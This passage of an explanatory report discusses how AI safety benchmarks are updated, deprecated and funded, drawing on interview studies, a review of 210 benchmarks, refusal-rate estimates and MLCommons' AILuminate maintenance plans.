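In the reporting phase, the maintainer publishes a report that identifies the affected release and gives the reasons and evidence for the decision, the date it takes effect, and any replacement. The maintainer should also explain how to read past results. For the meme benchmark, the report could state that scores on the public memes overstate how well leading models recognise hate, and that readers should not compare them with scores on the new release.

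San Joaquin and colleagues give two sample reports that announce fictional deprecations of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, based on its real flaws. In one case, a review had filtered out 68.3% of the tasks it examined because of unclear instructions, unfair tests or other faults. The sample report has the deprecation take effect six months after the announcement, so that users have time to switch.

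In the last phase, notification, the maintainer posts the notice wherever the benchmark first appeared, marks the old release in catalogues much as journals mark a retracted article, and writes directly to important users. This is much easier if the developers named a contact person and wrote a deprecation plan when they created the benchmark, as San Joaquin and colleagues recommend.

Sometimes a benchmark's developers are no longer available to retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a case in which a university group runs out of money and a government safety institute asks it to withdraw a chemistry benchmark. When the group doesn't reply within a set period, the institute writes the deprecation report itself and adds the benchmark to a public deprecation list. They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities and could require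 companies that sell models in the EU to update their documentation after a deprecation notice. Benchmark developers could appeal, for example by proposing a repair instead of a full withdrawal.

Outside bodies have a role in retiring a benchmark even when its developers are still active, since the developers may resist a decision that devalues their work. AI companies have little reason to withdraw a test on which their models do well.

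### Who could set the thresholds

San Joaquin and colleagues don't say how many wrong labels or how much missing content should trigger deprecation. They treat thresholds as out of scope and compare their criteria to case law, in which guidance develops through precedent. Leaving out thresholds is reasonable because the same share of wrong labels can reverse the ranking of models with close scores without changing the ranking of models whose scores are far apart.

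An organisation that uses a score to make a decision can set its own threshold by working out how large an error would change that decision. Regulators could do this for any benchmark they accept as evidence of safety. For public benchmarks with many uses, the maintainer is best placed to set a default. It should publish the threshold at launch, before anyone knows which companies' scores a deprecation would affect, and invite outside experts to review it.

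Companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone, because they have a stake in the results. Li and colleagues propose that academics and companies develop shared standards for updating and retiring benchmarks, since the field has no established ones. Software developers have long had version numbers and deprecation notices that warn users off old packages, but benchmark users have no equivalent.

### Why developers stop updating

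Interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers often don't keep their benchmarks up to date. Only one of the five participants updated a benchmark regularly. The other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The participants accepted that changes in content and meaning could make a safety benchmark less valid, so lack of awareness doesn't explain why regular updates were rare. They worried more about leaked items and saturation, which they probably met more often, and they kept raising these problems even though the interviewers tried to keep the discussion on changes in meaning. Even the developer who updated regularly seems to have done so largely because published prompts leak quickly. This participant had more than ten years' experience and treated benchmark development as a recurring cost.

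The others gave practical reasons. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive because the team couldn't tell whether other developers were using it, even after sharing it on Hugging Face, a site for AI models and data, and presenting it at a conference. A participant who worked on mental health said that an update needs new, unseen data, which is hard to get in that field. Participants also mentioned the time and money involved.

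Some doubted that the scores mattered much. One saw safety benchmarks as part of companies' public relations, with no clear consequences for a bad result. Another worried that they give developers a false sense of safety. A benchmark developer with these doubts has little reason to spend months on a new release.

Five interviews can't show how common neglect is. Even in a random sample, finding one regular updater among five participants would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 62%, and Li and colleagues recruited theirs through their own contacts and social media. Four of the five worked in industry at the time, so the sample is weak evidence about university teams. Participants may also have wanted to appear competent, which would make them less likely to exaggerate their neglect. The interviews are more useful for identifying reasons for neglect than for estimating how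 many developers share them.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), the review that Li and colleagues cite, covers 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 89% test models on fixed data, 81% cover only known, predefined risks, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. Fixed data doesn't prove neglect, since a maintainer can publish a new fixed set every year. But when a benchmark uses fixed data and doesn't list what it omits, users can't easily tell when it has become outdated.

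Yu and colleagues recommend revising benchmarks continually. They cite one benchmark that draws on current news and forums, and others that repeat human evaluations every two months. They also suggest letting outsiders submit newly discovered failures and crediting them in the next release, which could help with the lack of new data and the lack of recognition for upkeep.

### Connecting benchmarks to real use

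Companies' internal safety tests don't have the same problems. The industry participants told Li and colleagues that these tests rely on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. New material arrives constantly, and companies need the results to make decisions. One participant described an ecosystem that "constantly adapts".

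Li and colleagues propose connecting public benchmarks to deployed systems, so that evidence from real use shows when a benchmark needs revision or retirement. They see public benchmarks and internal tests as complementary, and ask companies to describe their internal methods in more detail. They also suggest that an organisation such as the standards agency NIST could collect information on which benchmarks people use and share it with developers.

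The proposal addresses the reasons developers gave for not updating their benchmarks. If a developer knows that three companies use a benchmark, and that it doesn't cover a quarter of the harmful requests those companies receive, the developer has a reason to update it and a list of what to add.

The drawback is that the benchmark would be less open and independent. Companies usually can't publish user logs, so outsiders couldn't check which requests a company had selected, and the company could leave out a type of request that its model handles badly. If each company adapted the benchmark to its own users, scores would no longer be comparable between companies. Logs are also biased, because people whose requests a service keeps refusing may take them elsewhere. These problems would weaken the outside accountability that one of the interviewed developers wanted from benchmarks.

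A better arrangement would have companies report gaps in the benchmark while an independent maintainer chooses, labels and scores the items. A company could report how much of its harmful traffic the benchmark covers, which new formats it has seen, and when they appeared. The maintainer would then collect its own examples. Companies could still hide a gap, but this would be harder if several reported independently, and the maintainer could also check their reports against public posts.

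Outsiders can also connect a benchmark to real use without any company's help. Yu and colleagues combined published refusal rates with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot queries, to estimate how often a model fails to refuse a harmful request:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse about 2% of self-harm requests and 19% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of WildChat and sexual requests 5.93%. At these rates, the model would be expected to fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 requests of all kinds, and a sexual request about once in every 87. These figures come from the paper's appendix because its main table appears to swap the results for sexual content and violence.

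These estimates are rough because WildChat's users aren't typical of all chatbot users, and the collection will also become outdated. Maintainers could still use the same method, along with severity, to decide which categories to update first.

### How MLCommons maintains AILuminate

AILuminate is one of the few safety benchmarks supported by an organisation and a budget. MLCommons launched version 1.0 in December 2024, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, AILuminate has since grown into a family of benchmarks with 59,624 prompts and 477 images, and MLCommons has tested 109 models. The safety tests cover English, French and Chinese, and other tests measure how models respond to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

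MLCommons runs the official test itself, so it knows who uses the benchmark, unlike the interviewed developers. It also has agreements with AI companies that let it send thousands of harmful prompts without triggering their systems for detecting abuse. A small team that did this through an ordinary account might have the account blocked.

The safety benchmark itself has changed less than the family of benchmarks around it, and MLCommons still describes it as version 1.0. MLCommons has said that it intends to update the prompts regularly. In April 2026 it set out a plan for this, called the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, and expected to build the first working parts that year (MLCommons, 2026).

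MLCommons plans to replace prompts when measurements show they are no longer useful, rather than on fixed dates. Warning signs include a prompt no longer separating good models from bad ones, nearly every model passing it, or its results becoming too similar to those of other prompts. After each change, the system will check the balance across the 12 hazard categories and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

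These checks would detect saturation, but they could miss an outdated mix of content. A prompt about a hoax from 2022 can still distinguish between models very well long after people have stopped sharing it. If no prompt mentions a hoax from last month yet, there are no results on it to analyse, and the category for that type of harm can still look full. MLCommons should therefore also compare its prompts with fresh samples of real content, and require updates when coverage falls too low.

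Contractors wrote the original prompts to a specification, but MLCommons now wants contributions from its staff, member organisations, specialists and members of the public who have qualified and been approved. Broader authorship could help because people who follow particular online communities could add new code words long before a statistical check suggested that any were missing. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, and to send ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

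*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that AILuminate will last longer than other benchmarks. It scores 26 benchmarks on longevity, from 0 for no protection against known risks to 100 for full protection. AILuminate scored 75, the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. AIR-BENCH, the basis for AIR-BENCH Live, scored 4. The median was between 5 and 6.

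The score estimates how much risk a benchmark's design removes, where risk is severity × likelihood. For example, McGregor and colleagues assign a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like. The likelihood starts at 1, and restricting access lowers it to 0.3. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and the benchmark receives the difference, 0.56 points, before the total is converted to the 100-point scale.

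AILuminate's result warrants caution for two reasons. Six of the paper's eleven authors also worked on AILuminate. The paper's examples of protection are mostly forms of secrecy, such as hiding the prompts and judge models, so a hidden benchmark full of old memes could score well.

McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores elsewhere mainly to the goals of academic research. Academic venues encourage researchers to publish their data so that others can repeat the work, but a benchmark lasts longer if its data stays private. A university team can partly meet both goals by publishing its methods and a sample of items and keeping the rest private.

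MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also prohibit anyone from publishing results from the practice or demonstration versions, and say official results are comparable only within the same version and language. The ban limits outside scrutiny, because a researcher who finds a weakness using the practice prompts can't publish the scores that reveal it. MLCommons could allow researchers to publish such results if they clearly labelled them as unofficial.

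### Who pays for upkeep

MLCommons is a non-profit organisation with corporate sponsors, and it asks for more funding and volunteers. According to *AILuminate*, volunteers lead the working group's projects, and the group decides by consensus on matters such as which hazards to test. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part, along with academics and civil society groups. The companies know a lot about current misuse, but they also make the kind of model the benchmark grades. The mixed membership and a board that includes universities and smaller companies reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

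Government funding could provide more independence, but official guidance has so far focused on how to use benchmarks. The draft NIST AI 800-2, released in January 2026, offers voluntary practices for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three main sections cover setting goals and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. None is devoted to keeping a benchmark current or retiring it.

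Other official documents leave a similar gap. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes how to build an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, AI 200-2, which helps organisations design assessments for their own needs. That could make an organisation's tests more relevant, but it doesn't provide anyone to maintain a shared public benchmark. NIST acknowledges that there are "few guidelines for constructing reliable, rigorous benchmarks".

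PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also begun to test models itself, using data they haven't seen and starting with vision-language models. A public agency can keep a hidden test independent of the companies being tested, but the hidden data still needs regular replacement.

A small benchmark doesn't need an organisation the size of MLCommons. Suppose the team with the meme benchmark wants 1,400 new hateful memes. If a quarter of the candidates are hateful, as in the classifier-selected sample in *NaijaHate*, three annotators must each label 5,600 memes. At a minute per meme, that takes 280 hours in total, and checking the 2,000 hidden memes adds 100 hours. At $25 an hour, this work costs $9,500. Three months of a researcher's time at $100,000 a year adds $25,000, bringing the total to about $35,000 before the cost of running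 the models.

Under these assumed prices, nearly three quarters of the cost is the researcher's time. A funder that wants a benchmark to last should therefore pay for a named maintainer for several years as well as the original dataset. If AI companies contribute, they should pay a fixed amount into a shared fund, regardless of their results, and have no say over which items the maintainer adds or withdraws. The grant should also reserve enough money for a final deprecation notice and an archive, so that the benchmark doesn't stay in use simply because nobody is left to withdraw it.
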